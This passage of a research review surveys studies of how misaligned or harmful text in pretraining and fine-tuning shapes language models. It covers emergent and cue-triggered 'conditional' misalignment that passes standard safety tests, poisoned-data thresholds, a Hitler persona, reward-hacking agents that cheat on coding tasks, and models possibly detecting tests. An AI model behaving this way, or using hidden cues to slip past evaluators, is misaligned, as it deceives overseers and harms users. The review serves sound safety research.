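Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning, and their test only had models choose between two written actions. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a follow-up that addressed both limits. The researchers took a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. They trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of the misaligned documents, trained another on the same amount of the aligned ones, and left a third without either. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on math, coding and reasoning problems, with no safety training.

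As expected, the aligned-document copy did best on the multiple-choice questions and the misaligned-document copy did worst. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and all three copies behaved much better.

This order did not hold in conversation. On seven tests covering deception, blackmail and compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models, the copy trained on aligned documents and the copy trained on misaligned ones mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. The copy trained on misaligned documents did best on a test of concern for human well-being. When the models acted as agents, for example in a test of whether they cheated on impossible coding tasks, the three had similar average scores.

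The researchers tentatively suggest that both sets of documents make alignment failures more salient to the model, so it needs less reinforcement learning to learn good behavior. They also raise the less welcome possibility that the documents make a model better at noticing when it is being tested. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also didn't include a copy trained on the same amount of unrelated synthetic text, so it can't show that reading about AI caused the improvement in conversation.

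This is the best evidence on how far the effect reaches, and it counts against using multiple-choice results to forecast a deployed model's behavior. The documents changed answers to questions that resembled them, but the effect of their moral content faded as the tests became more realistic. However, OpenAI inserted the documents only between pretraining and post-training, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if they were present throughout pretraining.

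### When the text arrives

Two other studies varied when safety-related text appeared in training. Both measured responses to harmful requests, so they apply to self-fulfilling misalignment only by analogy.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They introduced Maini and colleagues' rewritten harmful text, refusal dialogues and tags for unsafe passages after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, and used only safe text before that point. Another model saw only safe text throughout.

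The best time to introduce the material depended on how the finished model produced its answers. With ordinary sampling, models that received it after 20% or 60% of training were safest, both before and after instruction tuning. After further fine-tuning on harmless math problems, introducing it at about 20% worked best. The base model that had seen only safe text was the least safe of the four.

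A method called SafeBeam worked best when models were trained with the "unsafe" tag from the start. SafeBeam generates ten candidate answers in parallel and repeatedly discards the half that the model rates as most likely to be followed by the tag. This depends on a reliable link between the tag and harmful content, and earlier tagging gives the model longer to learn that link. Consistent with this, a simple classifier could separate safe from harmful text most easily in the activations of models trained with the tags from the start.

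An earlier start also means more safety material in total, so timing and amount changed together. Sam and colleagues point out that more material did not consistently make the models safer, which suggests that timing matters too. But a nonmonotonic effect of amount alone would produce the same pattern. Separating the two effects would require models that receive equal amounts of safety material at different times.

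Lu and colleagues made this kind of comparison using their harmful scenarios and critiques. They trained two copies of a model on the same 500 million tokens of this safety text and the same 500 million tokens of web text, in opposite orders. After identical SFT and DPO, the copy trained on the safety text last had lost much less of its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Averaged over three seeds, its refusal rate fell by 3, 25 and 35 percentage points on the three test sets, compared with 13, 44 and 51 for the other copy. Since both copies trained on the same text, only the order can explain the difference.

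The protection also held under reinforcement learning. When the researchers rewarded models for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, refusal fell by 16.9 points in a copy that had ended pretraining on web text and by 6.1 points in one that had ended on safety text. Both learned the arithmetic equally well.

The protection shrank with more earlier pretraining. The same 500 million tokens preserved 9.1 points of refusal when they followed 49 billion tokens of pretraining, 3.0 points after 504 billion, and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. The 3.0-point result varied so much between seeds that the true effect could be zero. Developers now pretrain on trillions of tokens, so they would probably need much more safety text to get the same effect. The text preserved a general readiness to refuse. The protected model also turned down more harmless requests, and a separate classifier found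 little or no difference in how harmful the two models' answers were.

Tice and colleagues' results only partly support the idea that the last text matters most. Aligned text at the end of training had the largest effect on their base models. After post-training, though, the model trained on aligned text throughout did slightly better than the one trained on it at the end (13% against 15%), and the model trained on it only in midtraining did clearly worse (24%). Late text seems to have a large effect for its size, but some of that effect may not last.

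### Teaching a model where misbehavior belongs

Fine-tuning data can contain useful skills and bad behavior together, such as working code with security holes. Inoculation prompting is one way to train a model on such data safely. The developer fine-tunes the model with a system prompt containing an explicit instruction to produce the bad behavior, then leaves the prompt out when people use the model. The model can then learn the behavior as a response to that instruction, and is less likely to adopt it in general.

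O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to prepare a model for such data earlier in training, using text about misbehaving AI. They added a new token to the vocabulary of Nemotron 3 Super 120B, an open Nvidia model, and used midtraining to teach the model that the token stood for a "quarantine" mode.

The midtraining set contained 300 million tokens of synthetic documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. In a typical document, an AI in quarantine mode gives dangerous advice, such as telling someone with jaw pain and a heavy left arm to rest and take ibuprofen. A researcher then explains in a note that the AI would normally send this person to emergency care and misbehaves only in this mode, for the sake of safety research.

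After general instruction training, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 18,447 conversations in which an assistant gives risky medical, financial or sports advice. System prompts kept the model in quarantine mode throughout this fine-tuning. The researchers then tested the model without the token.

The midtrained model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model fine-tuned with the same prompts but not midtrained on the documents. Its average misalignment rate on six broader tests was 17%, compared with 41% for the other model. The midtrained model still picked up harmless features of the fine-tuning data, such as answering in German. So hundreds of millions of tokens about misbehaving AI can make a model more resistant to bad fine-tuning data, if they also teach it when the misbehavior applies.

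Adding more of this text helped only up to a point. The researchers trained nine models on between 10 million and 1.8 billion tokens of quarantine documents. Ten million tokens had little effect. Misalignment was lowest at 300 million, with rates of 26% for risky advice and 19% on the broader tests. At 1.8 billion, the rates were 38% and 26%, still lower than with no documents. Risky advice increased first, while the broader rate stayed about level until after 750 million tokens.

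Random variation probably doesn't explain the whole increase. The 300-million-token model in this series was a repeat of the main experiment with a new sample of documents, and its two rates differed from the original's by 5 and 2 points. The increases from 300 million to 1.8 billion tokens were larger, at 12 and 7 points. But one repeat isn't enough to estimate the variation well, and the true minimum could be somewhat above or below 300 million tokens.

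O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the cause may be negation neglect, models' tendency to learn negated and conditional statements poorly from such documents. Each document depicts misbehavior and restricts it to quarantine mode. If the model learns the depiction more easily than the restriction, adding more documents beyond some point might mainly teach it to misbehave.

They did not test this, but a simple check would be to score the model trained on 1.8 billion tokens before the risky-advice fine-tuning. At that stage, their main model, trained on 300 million tokens, gave no risky advice and scored only 2% on the broader tests, so those tokens had not made it misbehave by default. If negation neglect is the cause, the model trained on 1.8 billion tokens might already score higher. If it does not, the extra documents may have weakened the boundary without teaching misbehavior directly.

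Even at the best amount, risky advice could increase without the special token. When a system prompt told the main model that it was in "sandbox mode", risky advice rose from 21% to 38%. The ordinary word "quarantine" raised it to 51%, about the level of the unprotected model. Some of the protection also didn't depend on the documents being about unsafe behavior. Documents in which quarantine mode made an AI relate every question to baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or changed nothing, reduced risky advice by about 9 points on average, compared with about 31 points for documents about unsafe behavior.

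The recipe did not transfer reliably to other models in the same family. It was ineffective at 30 billion parameters, and at 550 billion it lowered the broader misalignment rate but not the rate of risky advice. Ordinary inoculation prompting, which needs no special midtraining, prevented risky advice better than the recipe did and prevented the broader misalignment about equally well. A developer therefore could not use the best amount of quarantine text for one model and procedure to forecast the best amount for another.

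### Pretraining and the spread of later damage

Pretraining and midtraining text can also change what a model learns from later fine-tuning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models could adopt different values after identical alignment fine-tuning if they had been midtrained on different descriptions of their intended behavior. Tice and colleagues, however, found that their aligned documents did not protect models against emergent misalignment, although the documents' benefits did survive a long round of harmless training on multiple-choice questions and code.

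*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether earlier exposure to misaligned text makes emergent misalignment spread further. Doing this in ordinary language would mean pretraining many large models, so the researchers built an artificial language and trained a very small model, GPT-2-small, on it from scratch. Each prompt is a sequence of symbols that stand for steps, and each task has two valid answers. For example, one task accepts either the last step or the first. The researchers arbitrarily called one answer aligned and the other misaligned.

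They pretrained four models, with misaligned answers making up 32.5%, 55%, 77.5% or 100% of the examples. They then trained each model to give aligned answers in all 96 combinations of eight domains and twelve tasks. Finally, they fine-tuned each model very briefly on misaligned answers to one task in one domain, and measured how often it gave misaligned answers in the other 95 combinations.

When the model was fine-tuned on the easiest task, pretraining made little difference, and the rate of misaligned answers outside that task stayed between 15% and 18%. With the hardest task, that rate rose from about 7% to 15% as the misaligned share of pretraining grew from 32.5% to 100%. Misaligned answers on the fine-tuning task also became more common, but this does not account for the increase elsewhere, because the rate outside the task rose from 20% to 37% of the rate on it.

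Askin and colleagues propose that brief fine-tuning on misaligned answers to a hard task can affect a model's behavior elsewhere only if the model has already been exposed to those answers. The figures appear to count every misaligned answer, including any the model already gave before the final fine-tuning, so pretraining alone could explain part of the rise. The shares were also far above the few percent typical of undesirable data in real corpora, and a "misaligned" answer in this language is harmless. The experiment shows that pretraining can affect how far later damage spreads, but its numbers can't be applied to a language model trained on real text.

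## How much undesirable data in fine-tuning changes behavior?

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, so researchers can vary the share of undesirable data more freely. More undesirable data generally did more harm, but the share at which harm appeared varied widely. Less than 1% was enough to make some models comply with dangerous requests more often. In one experiment, broad misalignment on unrelated questions appeared when 25% of the training answers were wrong, while in another it had not appeared at 90%.

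### Right and wrong answers to the same questions

Wang and colleagues found their thresholds of 25% for health advice and 75% for code by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 correct and incorrect answers to the same kind of question. They then asked the model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. An answer counted as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent toward people or promoted something illegal or unethical. Even at 75% insecure code, the misalignment was mild. This may be partly because a model fine-tuned on code often answers in code, which the grader does not count as misaligned.

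Ouyang and colleagues used the same model and set size for code, finance, health and law, with incorrect answers making up 10% to 90% of each set. They trained each model from three seeds and tested it in two ways. One test had 100 questions from the model's own field, and a judge marked some of the answers as poor or dangerous ("bad" in the table). The other used general questions like those of Wang and colleagues, and a judge scored how evil the answers were ("malicious" in the table). These are the results for obviously incorrect training answers:

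| Share incorrect | Code: bad | Finance: bad | Law: bad | Code: malicious | Finance: malicious | Law: malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 5% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 29% | 58% | 41% | 0% | 9.5% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 49% | 85% | 90% | 0% | 22.5% | 29.7% |

The table omits health because the published figures for malicious answers in that field duplicate those for finance, apparently by mistake.

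The models started giving bad advice at a much lower share of wrong training answers than it took to make them malicious. When three quarters of the legal training answers were wrong, the model gave bad legal advice 41% of the time but gave malicious answers to general questions only 2.3% of the time.

Subtly wrong answers produced a more abrupt change. When they made up 75% of the fine-tuning data, the legal model gave bad legal advice 10% of the time and no malicious answers. At 90%, it gave bad legal advice 85% of the time and malicious answers 46.5% of the time.

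In Ouyang and colleagues' experiments, the coding model gave bad answers 3% of the time when 10% of its fine-tuning data was incorrect, compared with 4% for the original GPT-4o. This contradicts their conclusion that even 10% incorrect data causes a dramatic drop in performance and safety.

The zeros for malicious answers may also come from samples too small to show that the true rates are near zero. A rate of 2.3% is one answer in 43, and the other rates also fit totals of about 40. With so few answers, a model with a true rate of 7% could still score zero.

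This may be part of the reason the two studies disagree. Wang and colleagues saw misalignment when 25% of the fine-tuning data was subtly wrong health advice, while Ouyang and colleagues saw none when 50% was subtly wrong financial or legal advice. For code, Wang and colleagues saw mild misalignment at 75%, and Ouyang and colleagues saw none at 90%. The studies used different training answers and judges. Ouyang and colleagues also turned off the randomness in the model's answers, so their test would tend to miss occasional misbehavior.

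### Harmful compliance

Much smaller shares do damage when the examples show an assistant complying with harmful requests and the test measures the same behavior. Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, trained Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests and then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples. Most were school math problems, and the rest paired a harmful request with a harmful answer.

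The researchers then gave the model 1,000 new harmful requests. A classifier judged 2.2% of its answers harmful when the fine-tuning set contained no harmful examples, 16.2% when 10% of the examples were harmful, 57.3% at 30% and 71.3% at 50%. Repeated runs differed by less than a percentage point. At the 10% share, 100 harmful examples made the model about seven times as likely to give a harmful answer. Its math accuracy fell only from 41.1% to 39.9%, so a customer who checked only that would probably not have noticed a problem.

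*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested shares below 1%. The researchers fine-tuned three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 10,000 ordinary chats, with and without 66 to 97 unsafe examples. In one unsafe example, the assistant explains how to persuade people that the Rwandan genocide never happened. The unsafe examples came from three sources. Each run that included them used a single source, and the researchers tested the resulting model on requests from that source. The test counted only answers that carried out the harmful request in full.

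The unsafe examples increased compliance in all nine comparisons, by 4 to 24 percentage points. For the largest model, Llama3.1-8B, compliance rose from 32.0% to 40.7% on one test, from 62% to 86% on another and from 56% to 60% on the third.

None of these differences is strong evidence on its own, because the reported rates are consistent with tests of only 10 or 30 requests, each answered five times. Together they are stronger evidence, since all nine moved in the same direction. Training also made five passes through the data, so each unsafe example was used repeatedly. Models trained only on ordinary chats already complied often, so these results apply to models whose safeguards were already weak.

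### Distance and the good examples

The compliance studies tested the behavior that their harmful examples demonstrated. For broad misalignment, the model has to generalize much further.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) found that after fine-tuning on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, models gave more malicious answers to questions closer to the training data. Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured this distance for 822 questions that users had put to chatbots, by comparing the model's internal activations on each question with its average activations on the training prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73. That figure uses the layer of each model that gave the best correlation, so a forecaster who had to choose a layer in advance would probably do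 somewhat worse.

They also rewrote datasets so that the same content appeared either as advice or as code. The code versions produced about half as much misalignment. This helps explain why insecure code has to make up a larger share of the training data than bad health advice does to cause misalignment, since the usual test questions look more like requests for advice than like programming tasks.

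Distance doesn't explain everything. When a quarter of the legal training answers were obviously wrong, Ouyang and colleagues' model gave bad legal advice only 1% of the time, even though the wrong answers demonstrated exactly that behavior. The good examples may account for the difference. In that study, they were correct answers to the same kind of question, so they taught the opposite of the bad ones. Ham and colleagues' good examples were math problems, which teach nothing about how to answer a harmful request. Only 10% of their training examples were harmful, but every example that involved a harmful request taught the model to comply.

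The rate of harmful answers also depends on which unrelated task makes up the rest of the fine-tuning data. When 10% of the data was harmful, Ham and colleagues measured a rate of about 20% with math, 24% with general instructions, 27% with sorting news by topic and 42% with labeling film reviews as positive or negative.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) produced a larger contrast in *DataRx* while trying to make models safer. They added one random example from BeaverTails, the public safety dataset where Ham and colleagues got their harmful answers, for every 100 examples of an ordinary task. On balance, the random examples made the models less safe, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to noisy examples. The table shows how often two models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests, averaged over three tests.

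| Ordinary task | Llama3-8B: task only | Llama3-8B: 1% BeaverTails | Qwen2.5-7B: task only | Qwen2.5-7B: 1% BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what a pronoun refers to | 16.5% | 79.2% | 21.1% | 80.8% |
| Medical multiple choice | 14.9% | 78.4% | 17.5% | 69.5% |
| Choosing a sentence ending | 21.4% | 55.9% | 20.5% | 57.3% |
| Writing code | 28.5% | 65.9% | 20.7% | 56.5% |
| School math | 31.0% | 67.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% |
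| Harder math | 15.5% | 53.8% | 21.1% | 39.5% |
| Translating paragraphs | 14.0% | 13.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |

The same 1% raised unsafe answers by about 60 points in one setting and hardly at all in another, possibly because the ordinary answers differed in length. Training usually gives every token equal weight. If a multiple-choice answer takes two tokens and a BeaverTails answer takes 100, then 1% of the examples supplies about a third of the tokens the model learns to produce. If the ordinary answers are translated paragraphs instead, that fraction would be tiny.

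The film-review result fits this explanation, since those answers are also very short. The large effect with code does not fit well, because programs are long. Nobody seems to have tested the idea directly, but it is a good reason to report the share of undesirable data in tokens as well as in examples.

### Safety training and training method

Ham and colleagues also varied how much safety training the model had before fine-tuning on the harmful examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers for each share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning set. For the last row, they skipped the separate safety stage and mixed the safety examples into the fine-tuning set.

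| Safety examples | 0% harmful | 10% harmful | 30% harmful | 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 beforehand | 4.9 | 48.1 | 78.2 | 79.8 |
| 5,000 beforehand | 3.3 | 22.8 | 61.7 | 71.1 |
| 10,000 beforehand | 2.2 | 16.2 | 57.3 | 71.3 |
| 1,000 mixed in | 0.9 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 15.7 |

More safety training changed both the height and shape of the curve. When the model was first trained on 1,000 safety examples, a 10% share of undesirable data caused most of the damage, and the curve was almost flat after 30%. With 10,000 examples, the curve rose most steeply between 10% and 30%. By 50%, the extra safety training made little difference.

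Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data worked far better than training on the same number beforehand. Mixing also halved the harmful share of the data, but that explains little of the gap. In the last column, 15.7% of answers were harmful after mixing, even though harmful examples made up 25% of the combined set. When safety training came first, 48.1% of answers were harmful with a harmful share of only 10%.

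Good examples can also reduce misalignment when they come after the bad ones. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and removed nearly all the misalignment by fine-tuning it on fewer than 200 examples of secure code. When they instead mixed 1,500 secure examples with 4,500 insecure ones, some misalignment remained. So we can't predict the result from the share of bad examples across all of fine-tuning unless we also know their order.

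Earlier safety training seems to matter less for broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse. Before fine-tuning, this version scored 7% on the misalignment test, mostly because of a few narrow faults. After fine-tuning on wrong advice, it was about as misaligned as the ordinary version. But when they used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, the version without safety training became more misaligned than the ordinary one.

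The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model, affects how much fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on seven harmless tasks at two learning rates, one ten times the other. The higher rate made the models substantially less safe on most tasks. It also usually improved task accuracy, so customers have a good reason to choose it. Mistral-7B, which gave unsafe answers to 65.5% of harmful requests on one test before fine-tuning, became substantially less safe even at the lower rate.

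For insecure code, the training method mattered more. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on the original 6,000 insecure examples. When they updated all the model's parameters, misaligned answers never exceeded 1.6% of coherent prose answers across three learning rates and one to three epochs (passes through the data).

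Drake and Eberstadt then tried LoRA, a method that needs less compute because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. A number called the rank determines how many are added. Broad misalignment was 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. They suggest that a model with few adjustable parameters can't build a separate skill for writing insecure code, so it falls back on a general tendency to misbehave that it already has. The pattern did not appear in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions, which stayed at about 2% or below at every rank.

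These runs all used 100% insecure code, so the share of insecure code can't explain the differences between them. A developer would conclude from full fine-tuning of this model that insecure code doesn't harm its general behavior, but would conclude from rank-1 LoRA that it does.

### How openly harmful the data is

Filters catch openly harmful examples most easily, so filtering would work better if those examples were also the most damaging. To test whether they are, Drake and Eberstadt rated how explicit the harm was in four datasets and fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on each.

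| Training data | Explicitness of harm | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% |
| Extreme sports advice | 66.1 | 6.4% |

The relationship between misalignment and how explicit the harm is in the training data is nonmonotonic. Misalignment was highest with medical advice and fell as the harm became more explicit. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that explicitness does not determine how far misalignment spreads, and they favor an explanation based on how close the training task is to broadly misaligned behavior.

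This comparison covers only four datasets, each trained with a single seed, and they differ in subject and format as well as explicitness. The figure for code may be low more because it is code than because its harm is subtle. Without it, only three advice datasets remain, and their descending order could easily be a coincidence. The result is still enough to reject the rule that more explicit harm always spreads further. Wang and colleagues' finding that subtly wrong advice did slightly more harm than obviously wrong advice also counts against that rule.

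### Adding safety data

Developers often mix safety examples into a fine-tuning set so that the model keeps refusing harmful requests, and here too an intermediate share can work best. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) had each model write harmful requests and answer them, then replaced its unsafe answers with safe ones. They substituted these examples for 0% to 30% of an ordinary task dataset, keeping the total size constant.

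In most cases, the rate of harmful answers fell as the share of safety examples rose to about 10%, then increased again. After math fine-tuning without safety examples, Llama3 gave harmful answers to about 23% of the requests in WildJailbreak, a set of prompts designed to get around refusals. The rate was 0.86% with 10% safety examples and 8.07% with 30%.

Fang and colleagues suggest that adding a large amount of data introduces noise that makes what the model refuses less clear-cut. Another possible explanation is that the mix of safety examples changed. The team aimed for half of the examples to be requests that the model had originally answered unsafely, but these made up less than 10% of the supply and may have run short at higher shares. They were particularly valuable, since leaving them out raised Llama3's average rate of harmful answers from 0.58% to 4.99%.

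Zhang and colleagues saw a similar reversal with Aegis, another public safety dataset. Adding a small amount greatly reduced unsafe answers, but adding more sometimes increased them again. They suggest that the model overfit to the particular risks in the examples and became worse at handling others. Neither group tested its explanation.

Neither these U shapes nor the explicitness result is evidence that a moderate share of undesirable data is good for a model, because neither study varied that share. Fang and colleagues varied the share of safety data, and their ordinary task data was all harmless. Drake and Eberstadt varied the kind of harmful data, and every dataset was entirely harmful. The OLMo-1B pretraining sweep found a mixture clearly safer than clean data, but none of the fine-tuning experiments that varied the undesirable share did. The closest result is in *Conditional misalignment*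 (2026), which mixed insecure code with ordinary chat. Average misalignment rose with the share of insecure code, but on some questions it peaked at an intermediate share.

### Applying a threshold to another model

The ranking of datasets by how much misalignment they cause seems to carry over better than the share of undesirable data needed to cause it. Insecure code caused less broad misalignment than bad advice in both studies of GPT-4o and in fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, so a developer could reasonably expect the same order in a similar model, at least with full fine-tuning. But the two GPT-4o studies had different results on whether 75% insecure code was enough to cause misalignment, even though they used the same number of examples. A developer is much less likely to guess the right share for a different model, task and training method.

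The effect also depends on which bad examples the dataset contains, not only on their share. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that some examples contribute much more to misalignment than others, and that the most influential ones differ from model to model. Two datasets with the same share of bad advice could therefore have quite different effects, and the same dataset could misalign one model more than another.

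A measured threshold is better evidence of danger than of safety. If a model misbehaves at 25% undesirable data, then 25% is too much for that model, trained and tested in that way. Good behavior at 10% doesn't show that 10% is safe, because the test may have been too small or its questions too far from the training data. Wang and colleagues found internal signs of misalignment at 5% incorrect data, when the model still scored zero on their misalignment test. Some models misbehave only when a particular cue is present, and according to *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), adding clean examples can strengthen that effect.

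A developer with a particular dataset can learn the most from a small sweep over the share of bad examples, using the model they intend to release, the same training method and the same ordinary data. Fine-tuning usually takes little enough compute to make this practical. The sweep should include a model fine-tuned only on the ordinary data, because harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals by itself. It should also test the behavior shown in the bad examples separately from behavior on unrelated questions.

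## Can a model pass safety tests after a small share of undesirable data has changed it?

A model can do well on every question in a safety test and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the undesirable part of its training data. *Conditional misalignment*, a 2026 set of fine-tuning experiments, named this problem. The misbehavior is as broad as in other cases of emergent misalignment, but it appears only when the prompt contains a cue, such as a request to write the answer as a Python string.

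The experiments tested two common remedies for emergent misalignment: diluting the undesirable data with harmless data, and training on harmless data afterwards. With either remedy, the models gave few or no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. A developer who asked only those questions would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

### Poisonous fish recipes

The researchers collected 3,000 recipes for fish and seafood, each with a poisonous ingredient, and 3,000 safe recipes for other dishes. One recipe for baked cod called for crushed oleander leaves. They built fine-tuning sets in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous, and trained GPT-4o and the later GPT-4.1 on them.

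They then asked each model eight open-ended questions, each in an ordinary version and a maritime one, and sampled 100 answers to each version. They discarded answers that were recipes, so the results would not include answers that only repeated the training data. The table shows results on three of the questions for GPT-4o trained on 20% poisonous recipes.

| Question | Ordinary version: misaligned | Maritime version: misaligned |
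|---|---|---|
| How to make a quick buck | 0% | 4.3% |
| What to do when bored | 0% | 8.7% |
| Whom to invite to a dinner party | 0% | 1.4% |

In both models, misalignment on the maritime questions rose with the share of poisonous recipes. The GPT-4o model did as well as the original on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, so that test would not have revealed the problem either.

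These rates are based on few answers. It is unclear from the published description whether each rate comes from a single fine-tuned model. If so, 1.4% represents one answer, which could easily be chance, and 8.7% represents up to eight answers, which would be harder to dismiss as chance.

GPT-4.1 was more misaligned than GPT-4o, but its misalignment was also easier to detect. According to the paper's main text, the rate of misaligned answers to ordinary questions was zero at every share of poisonous recipes. But an appendix reports that GPT-4.1 already gave misaligned answers to several ordinary questions when 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

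### Small amounts of insecure code

In the next experiment, the researchers mixed the original insecure code examples with ordinary helpful chat, in shares from 0% to 100%, and trained three models with different random seeds at each share. They asked the eight ordinary questions with and without a system prompt that told the model to write its answer as a Python string. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with this prompt, so the prompt alone does not cause misbehavior.

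| Model | No system prompt, any share up to 90% | Python prompt, 20% insecure code | Python prompt, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Models trained on data that was only 5% insecure code still gave misaligned answers when given the Python prompt. Other coding cues, including a note that the user was a professional Python programmer, also raised the rate of misaligned answers.

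DeepSeek-V3.1, an open Chinese model, behaved the same way with both insecure code and bad security advice. For the security advice, the cue was a request to explain the answer as if to a complete beginner, which ordinary users might easily make.

An even smaller share was enough in another dataset, which combined 3,000 harmless examples with 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time, but only when the question asked for the unusual answer format used in those 90 answers.

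### Why dilution can teach a model when to misbehave

The researchers suggest that fine-tuning can reduce a model's error on undesirable examples by making the model worse either in general or only in the setting where those examples occur. Harmless data works against the general change, which would increase the model's error on the harmless examples. But a model that is worse in only one setting can fit both kinds of example, so harmless data from other settings does little to prevent that change.

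In the recipe experiment, every fish recipe in the training sets was poisonous, so no example trained the model against treating fish as a cue to do harm. Likewise, helpful chat about other subjects doesn't train a model to write secure code.

If this explanation is right, harmless examples help most when they share the cue, as safe fish recipes or secure code do. Wang and colleagues used mixtures of this kind. A direct test would compare dilution with harmless examples that share the cue to dilution with ones that don't, using the same cued questions.

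The shape of a dose-response curve also depends on the test prompts. With ordinary prompts, GPT-4o's curve stays near zero up to 90% insecure code, but the original experiment found a rate of 20% with only insecure code, so the curve appears to have a threshold. With the Python prompt, the rate is already 22% at a 20% share of insecure code and barely rises after that, so the curve appears to saturate. A developer who saw only the curve for ordinary prompts might accept any share up to 90%.

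The rate in actual use depends on how often users supply the cue. If a proportion *q* of requests contain it, the overall rate is

(1 − *q*) × ordinary rate + *q* × cued rate

Suppose 1% of requests contain the cue, and the model gives misaligned answers to 22.3% of those requests and to none of the others. About one answer in 450 would then be misaligned. A tester who sampled real requests at random would need about 1,300 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. If the tester used only the standard questions, which lack the cue, they would see none, however many answers they sampled.

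Developers who know what the undesirable data looks like can write test questions with the same subject and format, but those who don't will struggle to guess the cue that triggers the behavior. In one experiment, the researchers tried to suppress the Hitler persona by training with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. This mostly worked when they tested the models without a system prompt, but the models often adopted the persona again when a prompt told them *never* to adopt unexpected characters.

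### Harmless training afterwards

Training on harmless data after the insecure code worked much better than mixing the two. The researchers took models trained only on insecure code and fine-tuned them on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful chat, again with three seeds. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. With the Python prompt, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times the rate without it.

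With 100 answers to each of eight questions from three models, that is roughly ten misaligned answers compared with one. Some conditional misalignment probably survived, but very little. Insecure code made up more than a third of these models' fine-tuning examples, yet their cued rate was about a fiftieth of the rate in the 20% mixture. The order of the data therefore seems to matter a great deal, as it did in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

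*Conditional misalignment* describes a more realistic case, an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to cheat during reinforcement learning and became broadly misaligned. After safety training on chat-like prompts, the model no longer showed misalignment on chat tests, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained on some tests where it acted as an agent.

Cued questions also revealed emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code that users request for teaching, which had not seemed to cause it. GPT-4.1 models trained on this data gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the researchers presented the questions as class material. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both cases. For GPT-4o trained on the teaching data, the rate was only 0.3%, so a prediction that this dataset would cause harm would have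 been right for GPT-4.1 and mostly wrong for GPT-4o.

### Signs inside the model

A developer who doesn't know the cue can look for changes inside the model instead. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to break a model's activations down into 2.1 million separate features. They looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on wrong answers, then tested whether strengthening or weakening each one changed the model's behavior.

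The feature with the largest effect, called the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better.

This feature was already much more active in models whose fine-tuning data was only 5% insecure code or subtly wrong health advice, but these models still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

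A small exploratory study of two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, found a similar gap with a simpler measurement. The experimenter fine-tuned them on mixtures of good and bad medical advice and measured how far their activations moved from those of a model trained only on good advice. The activations moved 28% as far with 5% bad advice as they did with 100%, and 45% as far with 10%.

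Automated judges detected the change only when much more of the advice was bad. With the first set of questions, they flagged a meaningful share of answers only when all the advice was bad. After an automated search for more revealing questions, they did so once 50% of the advice was bad.

Some behavioral tests can also give an early sign of broad misalignment. As Wang and colleagues raised the share of insecure code in the training data, the models began to write more insecure code before they became broadly misaligned.

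### Do these signs predict harm?

Activation drift alone shows only that training changed the model. Two models trained on the same good advice from different seeds would also differ somewhat, and the Llama study does not report how much. A model with 28% of the drift also does not necessarily have 28% of the harm.

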